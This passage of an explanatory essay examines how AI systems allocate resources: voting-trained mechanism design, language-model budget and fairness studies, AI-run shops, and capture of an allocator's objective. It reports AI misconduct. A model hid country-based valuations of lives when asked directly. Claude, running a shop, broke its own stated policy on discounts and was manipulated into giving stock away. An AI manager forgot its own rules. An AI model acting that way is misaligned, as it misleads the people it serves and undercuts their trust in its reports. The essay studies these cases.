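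The AI did less well when the players' coins were very unequal, according to the game-by-game votes in Koster and colleagues' preprint. When the poorer players had only 2 coins each, the AI's rule got 43.5 per cent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, although the simulated voters had given it 51.3 per cent. An AI that relied on simulated voters could therefore wrongly predict majority support.

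For comparison, the team trained a second AI with simulated players who tried to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. This AI was also trained to win votes, and its simulated players voted as before, differing mainly in how they responded to the payments. When the players' coins were unequal, it learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, whose votes should have been enough to win. But with real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing and the poorer players suffered too. Overall, 57.2 per cent of the 736 participants preferred the original AI's rule.

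The narrow margins make that result less reassuring. According to the preprint, the original AI won only 55.4 per cent of the votes when the poorer players had 2 coins each, and 51.4 per cent when they had 4. In these games, a rule that neglected the richest player and shrank the fund still got nearly half the votes.

Koster and colleagues warn that their method could lead to a "tyranny of the majority", favouring a majority at a minority's expense. They say the problem is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective, just as laws often protect them. They also say that they are not proposing government by AI and that elected representatives should decide which policies to adopt.

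Their reply is reasonable for the question they studied, since taking somewhat more from the rich is rarely tyranny. But many minorities are poor as well as outnumbered, and the main experiments never included a game with three rich players and one poor one.

### Work since 2022

The experiment used small neural networks, and the designers gave the AI no memory of earlier rounds so that people could understand its rule. Later work has changed the method and the objective.

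*HCMD-zero* (2022) removes the need for researchers to choose the rival rules. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review of the field by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, explains how it works. People first play two games under a rule that divides the fund at random, then vote for the one they preferred. The AI uses these votes to train a better rule, and the process repeats. After about seven cycles, the AI's rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. The majority still decides, however, and Tacchetti and colleagues say that simple majority rule risks disenfranchising people with legitimate minority views. They suggest selecting participants more carefully, using better voting rules and letting people deliberate.

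Other researchers have trained the AI to maximise total earnings without using votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave an AI a pool of 200 units to lend to four players over 40 rounds. Players could keep what they received or return some of it, and whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent. One rule the researchers wrote gave players more if they had returned more in the previous round. Anyone who returned nothing got nothing, and so had nothing to return next time. These players became a permanent minority, though they may have made only one selfish choice. Under this rule, at least one player lasted to the end in 60 per cent of games, but there was no game in which all four did.

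The AI also cut off players who returned too little, but usually let them back in soon. It produced about 150 per cent more surplus than the rule that shut people out, with less inequality. The researchers hadn't told it to value equality, but including people raised the surplus because players with no coins couldn't add to the pool. That reason for including people gives weaker protection to anyone who has nothing to add. A simpler version of the AI's policy, which the researchers could explain to players, was more popular.

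*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) also maximises the sum of everyone's returns, using an AI that tries to infer people's hidden traits from their behaviour. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the approach to networks of overlapping groups, but tests it only on simulated players.

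In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models play workers who elected one of themselves to set taxes. In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. They call this a "tyranny of the masses". The third worker was a permanent minority and couldn't leave, but this loss may not be severe enough to count as tyranny. In a run with 100 workers, the leadership changed almost every year.

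Madison would have expected this difference. He argued that a large republic contains so many interests that a majority with a harmful aim in common is less likely to form, and would find it harder to act together. The two runs aren't a fair test of his theory, because they also used different tax brackets and different measures of welfare. Even if he was right, an AI allocator might weaken this protection. If it were trained to win votes and knew what everyone wanted, it could find a majority that would benefit from exploiting the rest, even if its members had never met.

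*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to make an AI's objective easier to change later. A jury of models that represent different people's preferences ranks the AI's possible decisions. As society's values change, developers can update the system without retraining the AI, and they can check how each juror's ranking affected the result. Being able to update the system could help a minority that expects to win people over, but it would do less for a permanent minority, whose jurors could lose every time. The paper's early results suggest that the choice of voting rule can decide the outcome when the jurors disagree.

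### Why the majority held back

In the Democratic AI game, the three poorer players had most of the votes, but the richest player had the most coins to contribute. Suppose again that the players start with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and contribute everything. If the referee gives the whole fund to the three poorer players, they get 11.7 coins each. But if the richest player then stops contributing, they get only 6.4 each. They would do better to pay the richest player 11 coins, one more than that player could keep by not contributing, and split the rest for 8.1 each.

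This restraint doesn't require sympathy. Both AIs were optimized to win votes, and the one trained on realistic players treated the richest player better because it had learned how such a player would respond. A more capable AI might predict this response more precisely and pay the richest player 10.1 coins.

The restraint is much weaker if the minority is poor. Suppose three players have 10 coins each and the fourth has 2. If everyone contributes and the three take the whole fund, they get 17.1 coins each. If the fourth player refuses to contribute, the three still get 16 each. The refusal reduces the majority's income by about 6 per cent, compared with 45 per cent when the richest of the four refused in the earlier example.

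Views about fairness, as well as need, restrain people. In the Democratic AI experiments, players mostly voted for the rule they thought was better for them personally, but their views about fairness also predicted their votes. There is also evidence that people share more when everyone has contributed. In Baranski's (2016) *Voluntary Contributions and Collective Redistribution*, committee members contributed to a fund and then voted on how to divide it. Most contributed nearly everything they could, and those who contributed more generally received more.

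His later slides, *Baron and Ferejohn Bargaining over an Endogenous Fund* (2022), compare funds that group members create with funds the experimenter provides. Five people vote on how to divide the fund, and any three can pass a proposal. When the members had created the fund, 56 per cent of the divisions gave everyone something and 30 per cent paid only three people. When the experimenter provided the money, 10 per cent paid everyone and 80 per cent paid only three.

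Need alone can't explain the first result. The members had already contributed when they voted, and the experimenter reshuffled the groups after each game, so a majority had little to fear from the people it left out. Many participants apparently thought that contributors deserved a share. The second result is typical of experiments in which the experimenter provides the funds. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, analysed all experiments of this voting game through 2018 and found that, in the most common outcome, only as many people were paid as the vote required.

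An economy in which machines did most of the work would resemble the provided fund more closely. As in the tax model, the minority could no longer reduce output much by refusing to work, and fewer people could claim to have helped produce it. The experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because the people left out lost only a small windfall. Voters may be kinder when the losers would go hungry, but these experiments didn't test that.

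Wealth can also give a minority too much influence. *Coordinated selection of collective action* (Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) studied groups that had to choose which of several projects to fund together. The groups tended to choose the richest member's favourite, because people expected it to attract enough money. If machines supplied the money, the rich would lose this advantage too, unless they owned the machines.

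A minority with nothing to contribute could still bargain with its votes. Suppose machines produce 35.2 coins whatever the four players do, and three players agree to take 11.7 each and leave the fourth with nothing. The fourth can offer two of them 13 coins each and keep 9.2. Both gain by accepting, and the player who is now left out can make a new offer in turn. These majority cycles make it hard to settle on an objective, but they can also stop the same person from losing every time. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that they make democracies more stable, because today's losers can hope to join a later majority. But the fourth player needs at least two others who are willing to make a deal. In Northern Ireland, religion and national loyalty kept most of the majority together for half a century, and few of its members would have changed sides for a better offer on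 housing.

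## What do today's AI models do when asked to allocate?

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will divide a budget or decide who gets a job even if nobody gives it an objective function. Its answer helps some people more than others, so it implies trade-offs between them. Researchers have tried to infer these implicit objectives from models' choices, much as Bergson inferred Soviet planners' preferences from what they produced. In both cases, a researcher can misread a mistake as a preference.

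### Sharing out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models as the allocator of tasks in a simulated community. Its 12 members were smaller language models of varying ability, and the allocator gave them maths problems and factual questions, one at a time. Receiving a task counted as a benefit, like being offered work. A correct answer earned 1 point, and longer answers cost more. After each round, the allocator saw the return so far (points divided by costs) and the Gini index of how many tasks each member had received.

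Giving most of the work to the best members raised the return but also raised inequality. The researchers combined the two in one score:

score = (1 − Gini) × return

They ran 63 simulations of 50 tasks each and compared the models with some simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
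| Rule: choose from the members with the highest return | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour total output over equality. All 20 spread the work less equally than random choice did. But if they were aiming for output, they did badly, since none got more than 57 per cent of the second rule's return. Much of the inequality therefore added little to output. Grok 4, for example, did worse than the fewest-tasks rule on both equality and return.

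The researchers found a likely reason. Each member started with a public rating from a chatbot leaderboard, and the models with poor scores tended to give that rating more weight than the member's actual results. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the allocator's prompt included only the three most recent turns.

The score is also an objective that somebody chose. Under it, doubling the return fully makes up for halving equality. Someone who cared only about output would rank the second rule far above the rest.

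### Dividing a social budget

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 to divide the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion) among 12 areas. Each model did this six times per country, for 48 budgets in total. The prompt described each country's problems, such as youth unemployment and a housing crisis in Spain, and let the model choose the priorities.

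| Area | Models' average share | Typical European share |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 14–15% | 40–45% |
| Health | about 19% | 25–30% |
| Employment | about 11% | 5–6% |
| Housing | 8–9% | 1–3% |
| Families and children | about 6% | 8–10% |

The comparison exaggerates the gap in pensions, because the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, while the European shares for these five areas and disability add up to more than 90 per cent. The difference is still large within the five areas in the table, where pensions get about a quarter of the models' money and about half of the European total.

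Giving pensions a smaller share than European governments typically do isn't necessarily a mistake, since real budgets partly reflect how many pensioners vote. But pensions are promises that people have planned their lives around. The models' average would leave Spain with about $60 billion a year for pensions, compared with about $166 billion at the typical European share. Making that change suddenly would impoverish many retired people.

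Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. This is plausible, but the prompt mentioned both problems, and the researchers didn't test a prompt that left them out.

The allocations also depended on the model. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 26 per cent and GPT-4o gave them 8 per cent, a difference of about $69 billion a year. The two most similar models were Claude, which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese, so the developer's country was a poor predictor of how a model would allocate. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7 to 24 per cent in response to the same prompt, so a finance ministry that asked only once could not tell where in that range its answer fell.

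### Judging whether a share is fair

If a personal assistant like Parson's Mini-Max were a language model, it might reject shares its user would accept. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgements with those of 150 people, who each judged ten divisions of a treasure among four pirates.

In one example, you value the whole treasure at $236 and receive a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to you. This share is proportional because it is worth more than $59, a quarter of the total. But if another pirate has the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, which you value at $101 together, you would rather have that share. The division is then not envy-free.

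People and models both judged envy-free divisions fair more often than merely proportional ones, but most models were stricter. Asked whether a share was acceptable, people said yes in 73 per cent of the cases compared, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, said yes in 30 per cent. Given the choice to keep the share or swap it for another pirate's, people kept it 31 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 26 per cent. Models made more than 80 per cent of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people made fewer than half. Some people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

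The wording also affected how models reasoned. The three models whose written reasoning the researchers examined often checked whether a share was proportional or envy-free when asked if it was acceptable. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A designer may therefore choose a standard of fairness through the wording of a question without realising it.

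Stricter assistants wouldn't necessarily make an allocation fairer. Two families can't divide one flat, so an envy-free division may not exist, and assistants that insisted on one could block a compromise both families would have accepted. The experiment is limited evidence about flats, though, because it left out need, most of the people in it lived in the United States or Canada, and the models judged their own shares instead of deciding what everyone should get.

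### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover models' objectives more directly. They used a list of 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They put each question in both orders, because models often favour the first or second option regardless of what it says. They then looked for utilities that would best explain the answers, assuming that the chance of a model choosing x over y is

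Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies between answers, and Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. If the averages are equal, each outcome has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The formula fitted the larger models' answers well, and fewer than 1 per cent of their preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle.

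To compare lives, the researchers estimated the utility of saving N people from each country as

a ln N + b

Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, but b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Saving one Japanese person then has the same utility as saving about ten Americans, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers inferred roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o. They also found that the model valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. They said the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

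The exact rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the original questions, the model chose which of two events it would prefer, such as saving some people in one country or some in another, without being told that the people in the other option would die. A critic reran the experiment with the team's code and got a rate of about 6 American lives to 1 Japanese life. When the critic stated the deaths in the question, the rate fell to 1.7 to 1. The study's lead author replied that the original questions were meant to compare pieces of news about the world, and that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1 to 1.

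That reply makes the result less alarming, because preferring one piece of news to another is different from deciding whom to save. The logarithmic formula is another reason for caution, because it implies that saving 200 people instead of 100 adds no more utility than saving 2 instead of 1. Few people would want a health service to follow that rule, and the answers may not measure the value of lives at all.

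### Newer models and other contexts

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the experiment with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 50 outcomes. They asked the questions both on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking barely changed, but the exchange rates did. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude it was 3.68 times. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death for six of seven world regions, compared with none when it had no writing task.

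An AI allocator needs stable numbers as well as a stable ranking, because it uses the numbers to set prices. In the two-person example, changing the welfare weights from 1:1 to 2.47:1 would change the division of goods from 50/50 to 71/29. A change of context could therefore move about a fifth of the goods even if nobody had changed their mind about who deserved them.

Ordinary purchases raise a similar problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), models read a description of someone's preferences, then judged flights, holiday flats and hotel rooms for that person. Their answers to different kinds of question didn't fit a single set of dollar values. An assistant like Mini-Max would need to be more consistent before Max could rely on it for prices.

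Other research on newer models doesn't settle whether they still value lives unequally. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but it covers which countries the models trust and whose growing influence they would welcome, not whose lives they would save. An unofficial replication compared lives by race and sex and found that only one model, Grok 4 Fast, valued them about equally. Its method was similar to the original study's, so the same objection about wording applies.

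Researchers also have to decide what an unbiased answer would look like. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) compares the value that models put on an hour's delay in different countries with each country's income. In response to one prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued the hour at $25 for most countries, and the study classed 98.1 per cent of African countries as "overvalued", meaning that the model's figure was higher than local incomes would predict. This benchmark, like Negishi's weights, gives more weight to the rich. Someone who thought everybody's time mattered equally would consider $25 everywhere the unbiased answer.

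### Persuading the allocator

Shi and colleagues also tried to persuade ten of their models to share work more equally. Promising a reward or threatening a penalty in the instructions raised the equality measure by 0.08 on average, while appeals to evidence or values raised it by only 0.02 or 0.03. Threatening Claude Sonnet 4 with a penalty had the largest effect, raising its equality measure from 0.49 to 0.72 and reducing its return by about a quarter. Limiting DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to one sentence of explanation lowered its equality measure from 0.59 to 0.45.

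This is partly a useful feature, though the researchers treat it as a vulnerability. They put the threats and promises in the system prompt, where an operator normally gives instructions. A legislature would also want an allocator to change its behaviour when the law changed. The danger is that someone with no authority over the objective could change it too, for instance by asking for a lower price.

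In *Project Vend*, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and the AI safety firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. They instructed Claude to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff.

The shop Claude ran lost money. Customers talked Claude into offering numerous discount codes, and it gave some things away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25 per cent staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

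Claude had an explicit objective, but the prices it charged often depended on who was willing to ask for a lower one. Anthropic suspects this happened because Claude was trained to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A public service that worked this way would treat confident people with time to argue better than people who paid the first price they saw.

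Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used newer versions of Claude and better tools and largely eliminated weeks with losses. Anthropic also added an AI "CEO" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the CEO tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The CEO used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same weaknesses. Making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more than adding the CEO. By then staff had also grown tired of asking for deals, so it is hard to tell how much the AI had improved.

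The AI shopkeeper also ran an election badly. During a vote on a name for the CEO, one employee said that their whole part of the company had voted for a particular name, and the AI accepted this without evidence. It then mistook the vote for one on who should be CEO and announced that a member of staff had won the job, and Anthropic had to step in. An AI allocator that took its objective from a vote would need a much more reliable way to count votes.

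Wall Street Journal reporters also tested the shopkeeper and manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### AI-run shops in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that an AI agent named Luna handles its hiring, stock and prices. In The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), another visitor found no price tags and an unusually large number of candles. Slashdot reported that by September the shop was losing money quickly. Andon's AI-run café in Stockholm had similar trouble with stock. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of its AI manager ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

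These are mostly failures of competence, and they are weak evidence of whose interests the AI favours. Luna's treatment of staff is more relevant. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. Many human managers would have made the same decision, but a manager that forgets its own rules may treat two workers differently for the same conduct. Andon Labs limits the harm by formally employing the staff itself and guaranteeing their pay (Fortune, 2026).

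### How these values could enter a purpose-built allocator

Designers of a real allocator would probably not rely on a chatbot alone. They could give optimisation software an explicit formula, and it would not lower a price because a customer asked. The formula would also set the welfare weights, regardless of a language model's answers about the value of Japanese and American lives. Project Vend is therefore weak evidence about how such a system would set prices.

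But the designers might still use a language model to supply the numbers for the formula. It could, for example, read tenants' letters and estimate how badly each household needs heating. If persuasive letters led the model to overestimate some households' needs, that would have the same effect as raising those households' welfare weights, as with a Mini-Max that exaggerates. Auditors would miss the error if they checked only the formula.

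Auditors could catch some of this by swapping the names, nationalities or writing styles in the letters and checking whether the estimates changed. They could also compare the results with those of a simple rule, which would have exposed the poor performance of many models in the work-sharing simulation. But a model that passed with one set of questions might fail in another context, as Claude's changing exchange rates suggest. Auditors would therefore need to test it on the kinds of letters it would read in use.

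Besides writing rules for their models' behaviour, developers can try to change a model's implicit values by retraining it on the preferences they want it to have. Mazeika and colleagues did this with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, using the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. A language model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data, so the assembly's preferences may have reflected that model's values too. A government or company could use the same method to train a model to pursue a narrow objective.

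## Who can bend the objective after it has been chosen?

People who lose the argument over an objective can still try to change what the AI does with it. A legislature enacts a few numbers, but a price also depends on definitions, data, training, instructions and exceptions, and unelected people control most of these. Capture happens when a private interest gains influence over the objective or any of these later steps. Parson considers capture the biggest risk with Max's objective.

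### From a law to a price

Suppose a legislature tells Pigovian Max to value a year of healthy life at $100,000. Each year a steelworks emits 1,000 tonnes of smoke, which shortens its neighbours' healthy lives by 100 years in total, so the tax should be $10 million a year. Even if the legislators never change the $100,000, five later decisions could reduce the tax.

| Step | Decision | Who has influence | Annual tax afterwards |
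|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Count only illness that a doctor has diagnosed, which omits a fifth of the harm | Officials, medical advisers, industry lobbyists | $8.0 million |
| Data | Rely on the steelworks' own sensors, which miss a tenth of the smoke | The firm and its equipment supplier | $7.2 million |
| Training | Treat overestimates of harm as twice as bad as underestimates | Engineers and their managers | $6.0 million |
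| Deployment instructions | Charge 80 per cent of any new tax during a transition | The agency or contractor that runs Max | $4.8 million |
| Override | Take a quarter off to protect jobs | A minister or senior official | $3.6 million |

Officials would probably publish the definition, but few readers would notice what it left out. People with undiagnosed asthma often can't easily see a doctor, so poorer neighbours would count for less under the narrower definition, even though no one's welfare weight had changed.

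Bad data are hard to detect without a second source, so the steelworks' neighbours would need sensors of their own. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during it. The deception began to come to light after researchers from West Virginia University measured emissions from some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

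The training decision is probably the hardest to spot. Suppose the true harm could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the central estimate, with every value equally likely. A model that penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally will choose the central estimate. If overestimates count double, it will choose the value with a third of the possibilities below it, which is five-sixths of the central estimate. An engineer can make this change by editing one number in a file and describe it as caution, and the model will simply produce lower estimates from then on.

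The last two steps can look respectable. Parson himself recommends phasing in large changes gradually, so an 80 per cent rate would raise suspicion only if the transition never ended. RealPage's "guardrails", which overrode its models' rent recommendations, were instructions of this kind. An override leaves a record if the system keeps a log, but the log helps only if somebody outside the agency can read it.

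The steelworks now pays 36 per cent of the tax the legislators thought they had set. None of the five decisions is outrageous on its own, and each could have raised the tax if different people had applied the pressure. But it is suspicious that all five favour the same firm, and a reviewer would discover this only by checking them together.

### Why one objective attracts so much lobbying

Rent-seeking means spending effort to capture wealth instead of creating it. Parson wants Max to reduce rent-seeking in individual markets, but he recognises that the process of setting Max's objective is "a concentrated opportunity for rent-seeking that overwhelms all others". Anyone who could skew it even slightly might become enormously rich or reshape society.

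A model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980 shows how expensive such a fight could become. Several contenders compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a contender spends x and everyone together spends X, its expected gain is

V × x/X − x

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so it keeps spending until V times this figure falls to 1. If there are n equal contenders, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend

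V(n − 1)/n

Two contenders therefore spend half the value of the prize in total, and ten spend 90 per cent of it. If the prize is $10 billion, ten contenders spend $900 million each for an average net gain of $100 million.

If 100 separate markets each have a $100 million prize and two contenders, total spending is $5 billion. If a single objective determines who gets all the prizes, and all 200 contenders can compete for the combined prize, total spending is $9.95 billion. The prizes are worth the same in both cases, but firms that used to ignore each other are now rivals.

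Actual spending on politics is much lower than this model suggests. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there was so little money in American politics when the policies at stake were worth so much. One reason may be that a firm lobbying for a general policy pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else who wanted it. That supports Parson's idea of limiting the political decision to four broad numbers, since a steelmaker can't use a number like inequality aversion to exempt only itself. But it can gain much more from a definition or an override that affects only steelworks, so Parson's proposal may shift the lobbying to the later steps.

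Low spending can also mean that one side can barely compete. The steelworks saves $6.4 million a year from the five decisions. If its neighbours fought as hard to keep the same amount, the two sides would spend $3.2 million between them and each would have an even chance of winning. But there are many neighbours, and each may leave the work to the others. If they act as though only $1.6 million were at stake, total spending falls to $1.28 million and the steelworks' chance of winning rises to 80 per cent.

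### When the result looks like arithmetic

Parson fears that influence over Max would be easy to hide because Max would look objective and neutral. If a minister cut the steelworks' tax herself, her opponents could ask her why. But if Max arrives at $3.6 million, she can answer that this is what the harm comes to, and the neighbours need their own data and model to dispute it. Ceva (2026), in *Should an AI Minister Fight Corruption?*, calls this kind of answer "responsibility deflection". Officials can say that the computer decided, even when they chose its rules.

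But calculation can also make a decision easier to challenge. The Edinburgh researchers could test how the liver formula treated younger patients because it was written down. They couldn't have tested a surgeon's unwritten judgment in the same way. People without technical training sometimes challenge a formula successfully too. In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams, England's exam regulator used an algorithm that lowered almost 40 per cent of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and the government abandoned the algorithm's grades four days after publishing them. The pupils could fall back on their teachers' grades, as Boston's parents could on the old timetable.

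Max's apparent neutrality could also hide a change in its objective. Parson thinks it would be a small step from taxing clear harms to rewarding conformity, piety or obedience to the authorities. Suppose Max adds a surcharge to train tickets into the capital on the day of a demonstration. Police overtime is a real cost that travellers impose on others, so the surcharge looks like any other tax on an externality. But it also makes protesting harder to afford, especially for the poor.

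### Kasy and the means of prediction

A system's owners may be able to change its objective without persuading anyone, whereas lobbyists have to persuade whoever runs it. Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, argues that the people who control data, computing power, expertise and energy determine what AI systems optimise for. He thinks public debate pays too much attention to AI that fails at its task. Software that rejects job applicants who seem likely to join a union is controversial even when its predictions are perfect, because employers and workers want different things.

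Kasy explains the concentration of control partly through scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as developers make it bigger and train it on more data. In one well-known estimate for language models, the average prediction error is

A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28 + L

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, A and B are constants, and L is a minimum that no amount of scaling can remove. Halving the first term takes a model nearly 8 times as large, and halving the second takes about 12 times as much text. Companies responded by spending billions on data centres, which universities and other non-commercial developers couldn't match.

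He doesn't think individual privacy rights can correct this. Suppose a health insurer wants to learn which publicly known facts predict a disease. It promises volunteers that nobody will be able to tell whether their records were in the data, and it can keep that promise by using a careful statistical method. The insurer can still learn the pattern and refuse cover to everyone who fits it, including people who never shared their records. An AI allocator could estimate how much you would pay from other people's purchases in the same way.

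Kasy's account of who has power is a little too simple. RealPage controlled its software but wrote the objective to suit its customers, the landlords. The scaling law supports his account but also weakens it, because a much smaller model can be only somewhat worse, and a finance ministry doesn't need the best model to calculate a smoke tax. His argument is strongest for data and expertise. A ministry can rent computers from several companies, but if only one contractor understands how Max estimates harm, officials have to trust that contractor about the result.

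A planning system could even keep serving its original owner's aims after it changes hands. Parson considers one route to Max in which a government takes over planning systems that private firms have built. He warns that those systems may not be able to measure people's well-being or harm to outsiders. Officials under pressure to start quickly might then settle for what the systems already measured, such as sales.

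Kasy proposes giving the people affected by an AI system a say in its objective. He thinks a national election every four years is too blunt for this. One option is sortition, in which a randomly selected group meets regularly, hears evidence and decides, much like a jury. Another is liquid democracy, in which everybody can vote on each issue or delegate their vote to someone, who may delegate it again.

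It is hard to say who is affected, though. The smoke tax matters to the neighbours, the steelworkers and anyone who buys a car. If the neighbours are one in a thousand people, a random jury of 100 has about a 90 per cent chance of including none of them. A jury of neighbours alone would have little reason to care about the price of steel. The organisers could reserve seats for each group, but then they would be deciding how much each group counts, which the jury was partly meant to settle.

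Critics also doubt that ordinary people could judge the technical choices. Kasy replies that the details of AI are complicated, but the fact that it maximises a measurable objective is not. This is a good reply about aims, and it also works for some of the later steps. A jury can't review the training code, but it can say whether Max should err towards taxing too much or too little when the evidence is uncertain. But somebody has to tell the jurors that this choice exists. They would need engineers who worked for them and had access to the system, and those engineers would have influence too.

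Experience with both methods is mixed. France randomly selected 150 citizens in 2019 to propose climate policies, and they produced 149. President Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three and his government weakened others. The German Pirate Party used liquid democracy, and a few members accumulated many delegated votes. Christoph Kling and colleagues found in 2015 that these members rarely used their power to defeat the majority, but this doesn't show that others would behave as well with billions at stake.

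### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). According to Anliker, a journalist at the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, he argued that Diella needs no salary and has no cousins to favour. He also called Diella his daughter and "very loyal to her father". He was presumably joking, but the presidential decree that appointed him made him directly responsible for the system.

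A system that can't take bribes can still produce a corrupt result if someone else sets the criteria. Suppose one firm offers to do a job for €10 million and has 3 years' experience, while another asks for €12 million and has 12 years'. The lower price and the longer experience each earn full points, and the other firm gets a proportional share. If price is worth up to 60 points and experience up to 40, the first firm scores 70 and the second 90. If price is worth up to 90 and experience up to 10, the first firm wins by 92.5 to 85. An official who wanted the second firm to win would only need to choose the first set of weights, and the AI would apply them correctly.

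The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). In December 2025, a court-ordered operation against an alleged criminal network at the agency led to measures against eight people. The Tirana Times reported that AKSHI's director and deputy director were among them, both under house arrest.

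Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that prosecutors have examined 19 AKSHI tenders worth up to about €59 million. They accuse officials and businessmen of choosing the winners in advance, inflating prices, and using threats and violence to make competitors drop their complaints. Police arrested the last wanted suspect on 26 August 2026. An appeals court has overturned part of the prosecutors' requests to seize assets. The latest report, Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*, from 3 November, says the former director remains under investigation but must now report to the police twice a month instead of staying under house arrest.

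None of this shows that anyone has tampered with Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and that the government had not fully explained how the system would oversee procurement. But if the allegations are true, even an AI that judged bids fairly would struggle to stop the methods used. For example, it can't choose a firm that someone has frightened out of bidding. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, yet AKSHI has handled some tenders as state secrets, which would keep most outsiders from auditing them.

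Ceva would use a system like Diella as a "sentinel" that flags unusual patterns in bids, while named officials make the final decisions and answer for them. This is a better use of the technology, because people who rig tenders often leave patterns that software can find. But corrupt officials could ignore the warnings if they went only to the agency running the tenders, so an outside auditor or prosecutor should receive them too.

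### The Pentagon and Anthropic

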